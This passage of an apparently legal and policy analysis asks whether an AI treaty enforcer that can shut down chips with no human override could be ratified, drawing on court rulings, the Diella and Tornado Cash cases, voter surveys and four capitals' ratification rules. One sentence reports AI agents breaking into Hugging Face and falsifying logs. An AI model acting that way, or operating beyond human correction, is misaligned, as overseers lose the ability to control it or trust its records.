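The Italian court took the principle of non-exclusivity, that software alone cannot make the decision, from EU data protection law. The same law lets a country authorize fully automated decisions by statute if it adds safeguards, as France did. These rules protect individuals, so an order to shut down a company's computer chips might fall outside them. A public body would still have to justify the order to a judge.

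### Albania: a minister without powers

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI program called Diella as a minister. Diella had worked since January as an assistant on the government's online services portal. It had recorded 972,000 interactions there by September, according to the Council of Ministers' website, as quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. Rama promised that public tenders would be "100% incorruptible" with Diella in charge (DW). A researcher quoted in Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* objected to the idea that "the machine is perfect, and we cannot go against its decisions anyway".

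Legally, Diella had no power of its own. The president's decree of 12 September gave Rama "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister (AI World's translation), and the list of ministers the president approved three days later did not include it. When the avatar addressed parliament that month, Rama had to give it part of his own speaking time (Koha, *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*).

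Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the relevant parts of both decrees. They argued that the president had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and by giving the prime minister duties that were not in the constitution or any statute. They also claimed that he had breached the separation of powers and the rules for appointing ministers.

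The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the judges did not rule on the merits. They held that the decrees addressed one named prime minister and set no general rule that the court could review. They also held that a fifth of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over powers, because the members had not identified a power of their own that the president had infringed. The court could not examine whether Diella was eligible for office, because it was a data-processing platform without legal personality and nobody had appointed it to an office.

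The judges nevertheless said that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that the official who holds a power remains responsible for how an AI system exercises it. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), they also required human oversight and a way to suspend the system if someone might manipulate or compromise its data. One judge agreed with the outcome but thought the majority's reasoning was too broad.

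Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought that a minister must be a human being who takes political and legal responsibility, and that presenting software as a minister was more than a matter of image. The majority's comments support the same view, but they did not affect the result because the court had found that Diella decided nothing. If Rama had actually let Diella award contracts, those comments would have been a strong argument against him.

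The decrees remain in force, although ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the court did not confirm that they are constitutional. In a separate lawsuit, Anila Bisha, the actress who lent Diella her face and voice, asked an administrative court in February 2026 to suspend it as a minister, saying that she had agreed only to the online assistant (Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026)). The people who maintain a system can also corrupt it, even if the system itself takes no bribes. Prosecutors suspect the heads of the state agency that built Diella of steering tenders to favoured companies, and had them placed under house arrest, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*.

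### Sanctions on a program without an owner

Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts on Ethereum, a blockchain (a record of transactions that thousands of computers keep in matching copies). Smart contracts are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when someone sends them a valid instruction. A Tornado Cash user deposits a fixed sum, such as 10 ether (Ethereum's currency), and later withdraws the same sum to a new address. Because many people deposit identical sums into one pool, outsiders cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts, in a procedure that involved more than a thousand volunteers.

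The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had laundered billions of dollars through it. Six users sued. The Treasury was relying on a 1977 act that lets the president block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A federal judge in Texas sided with the Treasury, but an appeals court reversed that decision in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* on 26 November 2024. Judge Don Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own and keep others from using, and that nobody, including the developers, could keep anyone from using the Tornado Cash programs at issue. He also held that the programs were not legal contracts, because there was no second party to the agreement.

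The ruling covers only smart contracts that nobody can change, and it interprets a single statute, which the judges invited Congress to update. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The developers could still be held responsible after giving up control of the program, although convicting them could not shut it down. A Dutch court had already sentenced one developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

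### The theft that Ethereum's users undid

Ethereum's users had shown in 2016 that "unchangeable" has a weaker meaning there than the word suggests. That spring, thousands of investors put about 12 million ether, then worth roughly $150 million, into a fund called The DAO (short for decentralized autonomous organization). It had no managers. Investors were to vote on projects, and smart contracts would handle the money. The fund's terms said that the code prevailed over any description in ordinary language.

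On 17 June an attacker exploited an error in how the program handled withdrawals. The program paid investors before reducing their balances, and the attacker's own program requested another payment between those two steps. An investor with a balance of 100 could therefore collect 100 repeatedly. About 3.6 million ether left the fund this way. Some people defended the attacker because the code allowed the withdrawals and the terms gave the code final authority.

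The same code kept the attacker from spending the ether for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software with a one-off exception that would move the fund's money to a contract that repaid investors. In a quick online vote weighted by ether holdings, about 87 per cent were in favour, but the holders of only around 5 per cent of all ether took part. On 20 July most of the network's operators installed the new software, and the money moved. A minority refused on principle and kept running the old version, in which the attacker still had the ether. That version survives as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

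No single person could have reversed the theft, but most of the operators acting together could. In theory they could have disabled Tornado Cash in the same way, despite what the *Van Loon* court said about its permanence, but the Treasury had no power to order a worldwide network to do so. The 2016 reversal was also unusually easy to organize because Ethereum was a year old, its founders had great influence, and many users had lost money.

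An AI enforcer could be much easier to stop than a smart contract, because the chips and power supplies it controls would be inside the territory of the states it polices. If both governments were dissatisfied with it, they could agree to replace the hardware. One government acting alone would have to break the treaty, and its rival might then treat the enforcer's last ruling as still valid, as the operators of Ethereum Classic treated the old record.

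### Explaining a decision and reversing it

These cases show that an automated government system can make decisions that nobody can explain, or decisions that nobody can reverse, without having both problems. Critics of automated government often combine the two objections.

| | Could someone explain the result? | Could someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| French automated decisions | Yes, by law | Yes, on appeal or in court |
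| Italian teacher assignments | Not from what the ministry disclosed | Yes, in court |
| Tornado Cash | Yes, the code is public | No owner or official could |
| The DAO | Yes, the code was public | Only most of the network together |

The Italian teachers won in court even though they could not find out why they had originally lost. Anyone able to read computer code could explain why The DAO paid the attacker, but the explanation did not get anyone's money back. Better methods for interpreting AI models would therefore, on their own, meet only the first objection, that people cannot understand a decision. They might also help with the second, that officials cannot overrule it, since judges find it easier to correct a decision they understand, but only where a judge has the power to correct it.

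In the specimen agreement's dispute over two linked training runs, the enforcer in version A might explain very well why it counted them as one, but no court could restart the chips. The judges could at most order their own government to pay compensation.

### Coglianese and Lehr's defence of algorithms

The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law allows American agencies to use machine learning, even to make some decisions without a human involved in each case. Congress may delegate power if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A learning algorithm needs a goal that people have stated mathematically, which is far more exact than many phrases the Supreme Court has accepted in statutes, such as "the public interest". The doctrine against delegating to private parties, which the court applied to coal producers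 in 1936, exists because such parties may use the power for their own benefit. Coglianese and Lehr answered that an algorithm has no interests of its own and is closer to a measuring instrument.

American law requires agencies to give reasons, but *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) argues that an agency can usually meet that duty by disclosing the algorithm's goal, the data behind it and the results of tests, without tracing how the algorithm arrived at each result. French judges are stricter and require an authority to explain in detail how it treated the individual.

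Their answer on delegation is strongest for systems that predict or classify, such as a program that selects tax returns for audit. It is weaker for agents that carry out long tasks on their own, because they may pursue a goal in ways that the people who set it would reject. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 had no financial interest in the break-in, but they still falsified logs.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument does not cover a system without an override. It concerns tools that an agency chooses, tests and can retrain or abandon, so officials remain in charge even if they do not review each decision. Courts similarly assume that Congress can change or end a delegation. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court said that Congress must abide by a delegation until it is "legislatively altered or revoked". An enforcer could have an intelligible goal and still fail to meet that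 assumption, because a new statute would have no effect on software that the government could not switch off.

American law more readily allows enforcers to act first and face review later. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago could destroy spoiled food before giving its owner a hearing, as long as the owner could sue afterwards. Version B of the specimen agreement is similar because the legislature can restore the chips after a month. Its defenders would still need to show that stopping a forbidden training run is as urgent as preventing the sale of spoiled food, and that a month is no longer than the emergency requires.

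## What voters accept: referendums and survey experiments

Judges have accepted automated decisions when somebody could explain and reverse them, but voters may view them differently. Voters affect ratification directly when a treaty needs a referendum, as CETA might have in Ireland, and indirectly through legislators who want to be re-elected. Researchers have surveyed people about outside enforcement of treaties and, separately, about decisions by AI, but no published survey appears to cover whether people would accept an AI system that punished their own country for breaking a treaty. An answer has to combine the two kinds of evidence, which is risky because people who favour strong treaties do not necessarily trust AI.

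### Climate treaties with penalties

Some of the best evidence on outside enforcement comes from climate policy. In *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*, Bechtel and Scheve (2013) surveyed 8,500 people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, showing each person four pairs of invented agreements with randomly assigned features and asking which agreement in each pair they preferred. The random assignment let the researchers estimate how much each feature raised or lowered support for an agreement.

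| Feature | What the agreements could contain |
|---|---|
| Cost to the average household | Five levels, from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of GDP |
| Who pays | Shares based on present emissions, past emissions or wealth |
| Countries taking part | 20, 80 or 160 of 192 |
| Emissions covered | 40, 60 or 80 per cent |
| Who monitors | National governments, the UN, an independent commission or Greenpeace |
| Penalty for missing targets | None, low, medium or high |

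Cost had the largest effect on an agreement's popularity. An agreement costing 1 per cent of GDP was 10 percentage points less popular than one costing 0.5 per cent, and one costing 2 per cent was about 25 points less popular. People preferred monitoring by an independent commission to governments monitoring themselves. Compared with no penalty, a low penalty made an agreement more popular, but a medium one made it 2 points less popular and a high one 5 points less popular. In the American version, these penalties came to roughly $11, $32 and $43 a month for each household.

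The low penalty clearly helped only in France and Germany. People who were lukewarm about climate cooperation also disliked monitoring by the UN or Greenpeace, probably because they expected those bodies to push for deeper cuts. An outside monitor therefore gains support only if its opponents think it is neutral.

Jordan (2013), in *A new approach to making climate treaties work*, reports that better design raised support from 29 to 47 per cent in the United States and produced majorities in the other three countries. Much of that gain came from making the agreement cheaper, so it is little evidence about enforcement. The experiment also did not vary whether a country could refuse to pay. The results show that many voters will accept a mild penalty and a neutral monitor, but not whether they would accept an enforcer that nobody can stop.

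Voters may still want someone else to punish violations. In data from 26 countries, Tingley and Tomz found little enthusiasm for responding to another country's cheating on climate commitments by doing less about climate change at home.

### Swiss votes on treaties

Swiss voters have voted on whether treaties should outrank their constitution. In 2010 they added a clause on deporting foreign criminals, and two years later the Federal Supreme Court indicated that the European Convention on Human Rights could prevail over it. The Swiss People's Party, the largest in parliament, responded with a popular initiative that it promoted as "Swiss law instead of foreign judges". The initiative would have put the constitution above international law, except for a few basic rules such as the ban on genocide. The authorities would have had to renegotiate treaties that conflicted with the constitution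 and, if necessary, leave them.

On 25 November 2018, 66 per cent of those voting rejected the initiative, and it lost in every canton. Business groups had warned that it would put hundreds of economic agreements in doubt. The result is good evidence that most Swiss voters did not want a general rule for breaking treaties. But rejecting the initiative did not remove any way out of a treaty, since Switzerland could still leave one whenever it chose.

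Swiss voters had also been willing to defy a particular treaty. In February 2014, 50.3 per cent voted for immigration quotas that conflicted with an agreement on free movement with the EU. Parliament took almost three years to write a law mild enough to preserve the agreement, and in September 2020, 62 per cent of voters refused to end free movement. Together, the votes suggest that the Swiss wanted both the restriction and the treaty, and their politicians needed time to find a compromise, which an enforcer that acted within days of a breach would not have allowed.

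A later vote will be about enforcement. In December 2024 Switzerland and the EU finished negotiating a package of agreements under which Switzerland would keep adopting EU rules in certain areas, such as transport and electricity. An arbitration panel would settle disputes, but it would have to ask the EU's Court of Justice what EU law means and follow the answer. If Switzerland lost and did not comply, the EU could take proportionate countermeasures, and the panel could review whether they were proportionate.

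Under the package, Swiss voters could still reject any new EU rule in a referendum, but Switzerland would have to accept countermeasures. The government sent the package to parliament in 2026, and a popular vote is unlikely before 2027. Opponents, who revived the complaint about foreign judges, want approval to require a majority of cantons as well as a majority of voters. The government proposed requiring only a majority of voters, which would be much easier to win.

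### Sovereignty in the Brexit vote

Britain voted to leave the EU in June 2016 by 52 per cent to 48. The pollster Lord Ashcroft surveyed more than 12,000 voters that day, and 49 per cent of those who voted Leave chose "the principle that decisions about the UK should be taken in the UK" as their main reason. Another 33 per cent chose control over immigration and borders. On these figures, about a quarter of everyone who voted wanted to leave mainly because of sovereignty.

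That figure is probably too high as a measure of opposition to outside courts. The statement is broad enough to cover almost any complaint about Brussels, and it sounds more respectable than a complaint about immigrants. When researchers at the Centre for Social Investigation in Oxford later asked Leave voters to rank four reasons, immigration came slightly ahead of the EU's role in British lawmaking. The two motives are also hard to separate, because EU law prevented Britain from limiting immigration from other member states. Voters seem to care who decides mainly when they dislike the outsider's decisions.

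### The robot judge

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested how Americans regard decisions by software. Each participant read one story in which a man named John Smith sought a refund on a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge or a lighter sentence for manslaughter, and lost. The stories also varied in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether John could speak at a hearing, and whether anyone could follow the reasoning.

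Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. Among 1,710 people in 2020, the algorithm scored 0.47 lower than the human judge. In a second experiment, which used only the bail story and included 5,086 people in 2021, the gap was 0.58. A hearing raised ratings by about 0.3 in both experiments, as did reasoning that people could follow. The averages below come from the estimates in the second experiment.

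| | Human judge | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Hearing | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning hard to follow | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning easy to follow | 4.9 | 4.3 | 0.6 |

An algorithm that offered both a hearing and clear reasoning scored about the same as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues conclude that good procedure could make up for the lack of a human judge. This holds only if the human judge's procedure is poor, because a hearing and clear reasons raised the human judge's score at least as much. International courts usually hold hearings and publish their reasons, so an AI enforcer would have to compete with human judges who already do both. If its main advantage was shutting down chips within hours, it would also struggle to hold a hearing first.

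The researchers attributed about 29 per cent of the gap to beliefs about accuracy, about 27 per cent to beliefs about thoroughness, and only 2 per cent to the feeling that John had a voice, though these shares rest on strong statistical assumptions. They infer that the gap may shrink once people learn that algorithms are more accurate. But participants had already read in the bail story that the algorithm was accurate "to a very high degree", the same words used for human judges, and they still believed this less of the algorithm.

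Keeping a person in charge makes automated decisions more acceptable. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 7,651 people. The gap disappeared, though not completely in every group, when a human judge saw the algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision, even if the judge barely examined it. An official who approves whatever the software proposes would therefore satisfy many voters, which helps governments sell such a treaty, but would not protect the people living under it from the software's mistakes.

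### Software instead of politicians

AI can look popular in surveys that compare it with politicians. Starke and Lünich (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, cite a 2019 survey for the Center for the Governance of Change at Spain's IE University, in which 25 per cent of Europeans were at least somewhat in favour of "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of their country". Two years later the centre asked people about cutting the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an AI with access to voters' data. 51 per cent of Europeans and about 75 per cent of Chinese respondents agreed, while 60 per cent of Americans were opposed.

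European trust in AI is unlikely to have doubled in two years. The second question also involved having fewer politicians, which many people would welcome regardless of who took their seats. Albania's prime minister made a similar appeal when he promised that Diella would make tenders incorruptible.

People answer differently when asked about a specific decision. In 2025, researchers asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should make ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country chose the human, and a short description of the human's expertise raised support for the human by only 3 percentage points.

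### An international body with AI in charge

Starke and Lünich came closest to asking about both subjects at once. They told 572 people in Germany about three ways of deciding the EU's annual budget: EU politicians decide alone, an AI system decides alone, or politicians choose among the system's proposals. Participants judged how democratic each arrangement was, how sound its procedure was and how good its results would be.

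Respondents thought the existing arrangement, in which politicians decide alone, was the most democratic, but they rated the mixed arrangement no worse on procedure and results. They tended to regard the AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. Setting a budget differs from imposing a penalty, and it involves political choices that a cap on computation does not, so people might judge an enforcer with one narrow rule less harshly. The result still agrees with the one for robot judges, since in both cases most of the objection disappeared when a person kept the final say.

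For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Their conjoint experiment compared proposals that put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and worked nationally or internationally. Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but international rules to national ones by only about 3.

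The country results are less encouraging for a treaty on AI, because people in China and the United States, the two countries whose agreement would matter most, did not favor international rules. The Chinese preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international ones.

Some voters might accept software that uses force. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in lethality and human control. It describes opinion as conditionally permissive. Unexpectedly, people who saw AI as more dangerous were more likely to support its military use. But people who support their own army's use of such weapons may still refuse to let a treaty body use them against their country.

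### After the first penalty

Support for an idea tends to fall once people see the details. Bechtel and Scheve first asked respondents whether they supported international cooperation to cut emissions "even if this involves significant costs". In the climate experiment that followed, respondents rated from 1 to 10 how likely they were to vote for each hypothetical agreement in a referendum.

| | Supported cooperation in general | Ratings of 6 or more for the invented agreements |
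|---|---|---|
| France | 68% | 45% |
| Germany | 73% | 40% |
| Britain | 63% | 35% |
| United States | 51% | 32% |

The comparison is rough because the two questions used different scales and some of the invented agreements were very expensive. The respondents were judging hypothetical agreements that had not cost them anything, and most had probably never thought about who should monitor a treaty. Opinions formed with little information can change quickly when politicians take sides.

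In an experiment published in 2021, Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg showed nearly 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States praise or criticism of international organizations and varied who it came from. Criticism had more effect than praise, and governments and campaign groups were more persuasive than the organizations themselves. A government penalized by an AI enforcer would have a strong reason to criticize it. The enforcer's most obvious defender would be the other party to the treaty, which in a treaty between the United States and China would be the penalized country's main rival.

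Li argues that Americans see an international body as less legitimate when a citizen of a rival power holds a key post in it. Li's experiment concerned an International Court of Justice ruling against the United States, and varied the nationality of the judge who cast the deciding vote. Voters might react similarly to the nationality of the people who build an AI enforcement system. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent of people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 27 per cent trusted China. If the two countries built the system together, both publics might be reassured, or each might suspect the other's engineers.

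A small shift in opinion would be enough to lose a majority. Suppose 56 per cent of voters favour the specimen agreement, the enforcer shuts down a large facility over the two linked training runs, and the government calls the ruling absurd. If one supporter in nine then changes sides, support falls below half. The Swiss majority of 2018 was much safer, since a quarter of it would have had to switch. The legislature could respond to the new majority after 30 days under version B, but only after the ten years were up under version A. Legislators voting on whether to ratify version A would know this.

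Voters may refuse to pay a claim made under international rules, as Iceland's did after the bank Landsbanki collapsed in 2008. Landsbanki had sold online savings accounts, called Icesave, in Britain and the Netherlands. The British and Dutch governments compensated their savers and, citing European rules on deposit insurance, asked Iceland to repay almost €4 billion, or about €12,000 per inhabitant. Iceland's parliament twice approved repayment terms, and both times the president sent them to a referendum. More than 90 per cent voted against the first terms in March 2010, and about 60 per cent rejected much milder ones in April 2011.

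Icelanders refused a particular payment claimed under the rules of the European Economic Area, but they accepted the general arrangement and stayed in it. In January 2013 the EFTA Court ruled that Iceland had not broken the rules, so an enforcer that had collected the money in 2010 would have taken it without legal grounds.

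## One AI-enforced agreement taken through ratification in Washington, Beijing, Berlin and Dublin

Suppose the United States and China have signed the specimen agreement, which for ten years caps the computation used in any AI training run, and have invited allies to join, represented here by Germany and Ireland. Each government must get one of three versions of the treaty past its own legislature and courts. Under version A, the AI enforcer can shut down chips for 90 days and nobody can stop it. Version B lets a legislature suspend enforcement after 30 days. Under version C, the enforcer only reports. No court appears to have ruled on a treaty of this kind, so every conclusion about the specimen agreement is inferred from rulings and statutes on other matters.

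### Signed but not ratified

Some treaties have many signatories that have not ratified them. In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements in an Uppsala University database and called the share of signatories that had not ratified the ratification gap. It was 28 per cent for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, 27 per cent for the Outer Space Treaty and 25 per cent for the Arms Trade Treaty. In more recent UN counts, 21 of 95 signatories (22 per cent) had not ratified the nuclear ban, and 25 of 143 (17 per cent) had not ratified the Arms Trade Treaty.

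The team tested whether the gap was related to a treaty's number of verification mechanisms, a rough measure of intrusiveness. It also tested whether being bilateral or having procedures for compliance and disputes made a difference. None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap, and treaties with more verification had, if anything, slightly smaller gaps. The team concluded that domestic politics determines the gap, but it based this on earlier research and individual cases, such as the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, not on its own data.

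This is only weak evidence that intrusive treaties are easy to ratify. The team did the work in a two-day research sprint in April 2026. Negotiators also drafted these treaties with ratification in mind, so they had probably dropped any clause their legislatures were sure to refuse. And a state that cannot tolerate inspectors may never sign, and so would not count towards the gap.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted the same 128 agreements, which date from 1817 to 2021, by how much oversight they provide. Nearly 40 per cent have none, not even a procedure for raising concerns. At the highest level, an independent body has access to check what states declare. Governments concluded 17 agreements of that type in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Checking declarations is only monitoring, so the Uppsala results are relevant to version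 C but provide very little evidence about versions A and B.

### Washington

The president decides whether the Senate votes on a treaty. VOA reported that President Trump repeated his objection to global regulation of AI in November 2026, while Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country, but a president would have to agree before the Senate could consent to a treaty.

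If a president did submit the treaty, it would need two-thirds of the senators voting, or 67 votes if all hundred vote. Denmark's five-sixths rule for treaties that transfer powers is stricter, though Andersson Sundén and colleagues call two-thirds the highest ratification bar among democracies. Congress could instead approve the agreement by a majority in each house, as it did for the WTO, but many senators would probably insist on a treaty. Either way, Congress would need to pass a statute, because private companies own most of the chips and the enforcer would need legal authority over them.

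American courts do not review treaties in advance, so the first case would probably come from a company whose chips the enforcer had shut down. Against version A, the company would cite *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, in which a private company's estimates were lawful because a federal agency had to approve them, whereas the enforcer would not need any American official's approval for a shutdown. It would also cite *INS v. Chadha*, in which the Court assumed that Congress can revoke a delegation, and argue that Congress could not restart the chips by passing a new statute.

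The government could answer that Congress has already made the decision and the enforcer only establishes a fact. The Supreme Court upheld a tariff law on similar reasoning in 1892. That law required the president to reimpose duties once he found that a country was taxing American goods unreasonably. But the president made that finding himself, and deciding whether two linked training runs count as one takes more than finding facts. Version A would therefore probably need a constitutional amendment.

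Version B raises the same objection for only 30 days, which makes it the closest case in Washington. The Supreme Court let Chicago destroy spoiled food before its owner had a hearing, but city officials had made that decision. Suspending version B's enforcer would take a new law. *Chadha* struck down a statute that let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision, because an act with legal effect must pass both houses and go to the president. A president who supported the enforcer could veto the suspension, and opponents would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto before the penalty expired.

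Version C is probably lawful, since the Senate accepted far more intrusive visits to chemical plants in 1997. A company might still object that constant monitoring of its chips is a warrantless search, a problem senators tried to avoid by attaching a condition to those visits.

### Beijing

China's treaty-procedure law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (1990), would take the specimen agreement through four stages:

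1. The Foreign Ministry and the department concerned draft China's text, and the State Council, China's cabinet, approves it. Negotiators must go back to the State Council before accepting an important change.
2. After signature, the State Council examines the treaty and refers it to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature.
3. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify.
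4. The president ratifies in accordance with that decision.

The Standing Committee has about 175 members and passes most laws between the full congress's annual sessions. Its decisions need a majority of all members, or about 88 votes. At one meeting in August, it voted to ratify an extradition treaty with Hungary, adopted a healthcare law and approved a new minister, according to Xinhua's *China passes healthcare security law, appoints civil affairs minister, ratifies extradition treaty* (2026).

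The Communist Party's leaders would probably have settled the matter long before such a vote. Under rules in force since January 2023, officials must report any treaty involving vital national interests to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes it (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). A ten-year cap on AI almost certainly qualifies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute China's delays in ratifying treaties to strategic calculation and to bargaining between the Foreign Ministry, the military and other agencies. The military would bargain from a strong position, because the foreign relations law of China (2023) gives the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, its own foreign-relations powers.

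No Chinese court can strike down a treaty. Officials check whether a treaty fits the constitution while they are preparing it, and the 2023 Foreign Relations Law forbids treaties that contravene the constitution. The NPC Constitution Office's *关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (2024), an opinion on the draft of that law, reports that nobody had found a conflict in more than 500 international conventions and 20,000 bilateral treaties. This may be because officials fix problems early or because they are reluctant to raise them, and outsiders cannot tell which.

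Version A would give them an unusually clear objection. Under the constitution, the Standing Committee decides on both ratifying and abrogating treaties, and the treaty-procedure law applies the same stages to withdrawal as to ratification. Version A would make the power to abrogate useless for ten years, which suggests that China would have to amend its constitution by a two-thirds vote of the full congress. This inference is less secure than the American one, because China belongs to the United Nations, whose Charter has no exit clause, and because officials would be unlikely to press an objection that the Party's leaders did not share.

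China has also tended to refuse outside judges. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *中国参加国际公约情况一览表(1875-2003)* (2003), a list of conventions, records that China joined the Paris Convention on industrial property in 1984 with a reservation to Article 28(1), which lets the International Court of Justice hear disputes. In 2006 China used an option in the law of the sea convention to exclude disputes over sea boundaries and military activities from compulsory settlement, and it rejected the 2016 award in a case the Philippines brought. Trade is the exception, since China accepted the WTO's binding rulings and joined the interim appeal arrangement. A cap on AI would affect both trade and security, and Chinese officials would probably treat it as a security matter.

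Official Chinese statements are a further obstacle to version A. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi made the same point in October (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). Chinese diplomats could argue that a cap keeps AI in general under control, but they would still have to defend an AI system that nobody could switch off.

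China is more comfortable with bodies that governments run. The day before Xi's speech, Wang signed the founding agreement of a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organization.

Version B is probably lawful in China, because no court could demand a say during the first 30 days. The Standing Committee normally meets every two months, so a regular session would usually fall between days 31 and 90. Version C is lawful too, though the military would probably dispute which chips the monitors covered.

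### Berlin

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China would sign an agreement of this type. That group includes Germany but not neutral Ireland, where data centres use about a fifth of the electricity.

Germany and Ireland would first have to settle whether they could join without the European Union. The EU's AI Act already puts duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and under EU law only the EU may conclude an agreement that would affect its common rules. Member governments would reply that national security remains their own responsibility. If the EU had to join, any member government could first ask the EU's Court of Justice for an opinion. In 2014 the court blocked the EU from joining the European human rights convention, partly to protect its own authority over EU law, but in 2019 it approved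 the investment tribunals in CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada.

If Germany joined alone, the Bundestag could approve the treaty by a simple majority, or 316 votes if all 630 members voted. If the treaty came through the EU and changed the substance of the constitution, it would need a two-thirds majority in both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The opposition AfD and Left parties together won 216 Bundestag seats in 2025, five more than they would need to block it. Voters could also ask the Federal Constitutional Court to stop ratification, as they did with the Lisbon Treaty and the Unified Patent Court agreement.

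Version A's narrow scope helps it in Berlin. The court's rulings on democracy protect the Bundestag from losing whole areas of policy, and a single cap on computation leaves the Bundestag in control of nearly everything else. Version A's lack of any legal protection is much harder to defend, because an owner whose chips the enforcer shut down by mistake could not appeal to anyone to restart them.

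A constitutional amendment would probably not solve this. In 1968 Germany amended its constitution to let reviewers chosen by parliament replace the courts for people under secret surveillance. The Constitutional Court upheld the change in 1970 by five votes to three, largely because those reviewers offered comparable protection. Version A removes the courts without a substitute, which probably violates the constitutional principles that no German majority may amend.

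Under the 1970 ruling, an amendment might save version B, since the Bundestag could intervene after a month. Adding a tribunal to the treaty would be simpler and might make the amendment unnecessary. Version C needs only an ordinary law.

### Dublin

The Irish government would need a Dáil vote if the treaty cost public money, and would have to get a bill through both houses before the treaty took effect in Irish law. The president could refer that bill to the Supreme Court before signing it, and if the judges upheld it, no court could later question its validity. Any citizen could also sue before ratification, as Patrick Costello did over CETA.

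*Costello* would be the main precedent against version A. The judges in that case objected to near-automatic enforcement by the High Court, and version A would not involve an Irish court at all. Version A would need a referendum, which passes with a simple majority of the votes cast, and Irish courts have refused to limit what voters may approve. Voters rejected EU treaties in 2001 and 2008, then approved both in second referendums after other governments gave Ireland assurances.

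Version B lets parliament intervene, but most of the *Costello* judges wanted the High Court to be able to refuse enforcement, as the 2026 arbitration act now lets it do for investment awards. A similar statute could keep the chips off while the High Court examined the enforcer's finding. Without a High Court power to refuse, version B also needs a referendum. Version C is probably lawful because Ireland would decide for itself how to respond to a report.

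### Which versions each capital could accept

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Only with a constitutional amendment | Only with an amendment, unless an American official can reject a shutdown | Likely lawful |
| Beijing | Only with a constitutional amendment | Likely lawful | Likely lawful |
| Berlin | Barred | Only with an amendment, unless a tribunal can review a shutdown | Likely lawful |
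| Dublin | Only with a constitutional amendment | Only with an amendment, unless the High Court can refuse a shutdown | Likely lawful |

The amendments range in difficulty from a single vote in Ireland to the consent of 38 states in America. Version B has an easier remedy than amendment in each Western capital, but a treaty that all three could accept would need an American official, a tribunal and an Irish judge. Any one of them could reverse a shutdown, so little would remain of the month in which nobody could interfere.

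### Making the software a tool of a treaty body

Governments might avoid these obstacles by giving the enforcer's powers to an international body run by people, which would use the software as a tool. But if nobody in that body could overrule the software, judges would probably treat the arrangement as version A.

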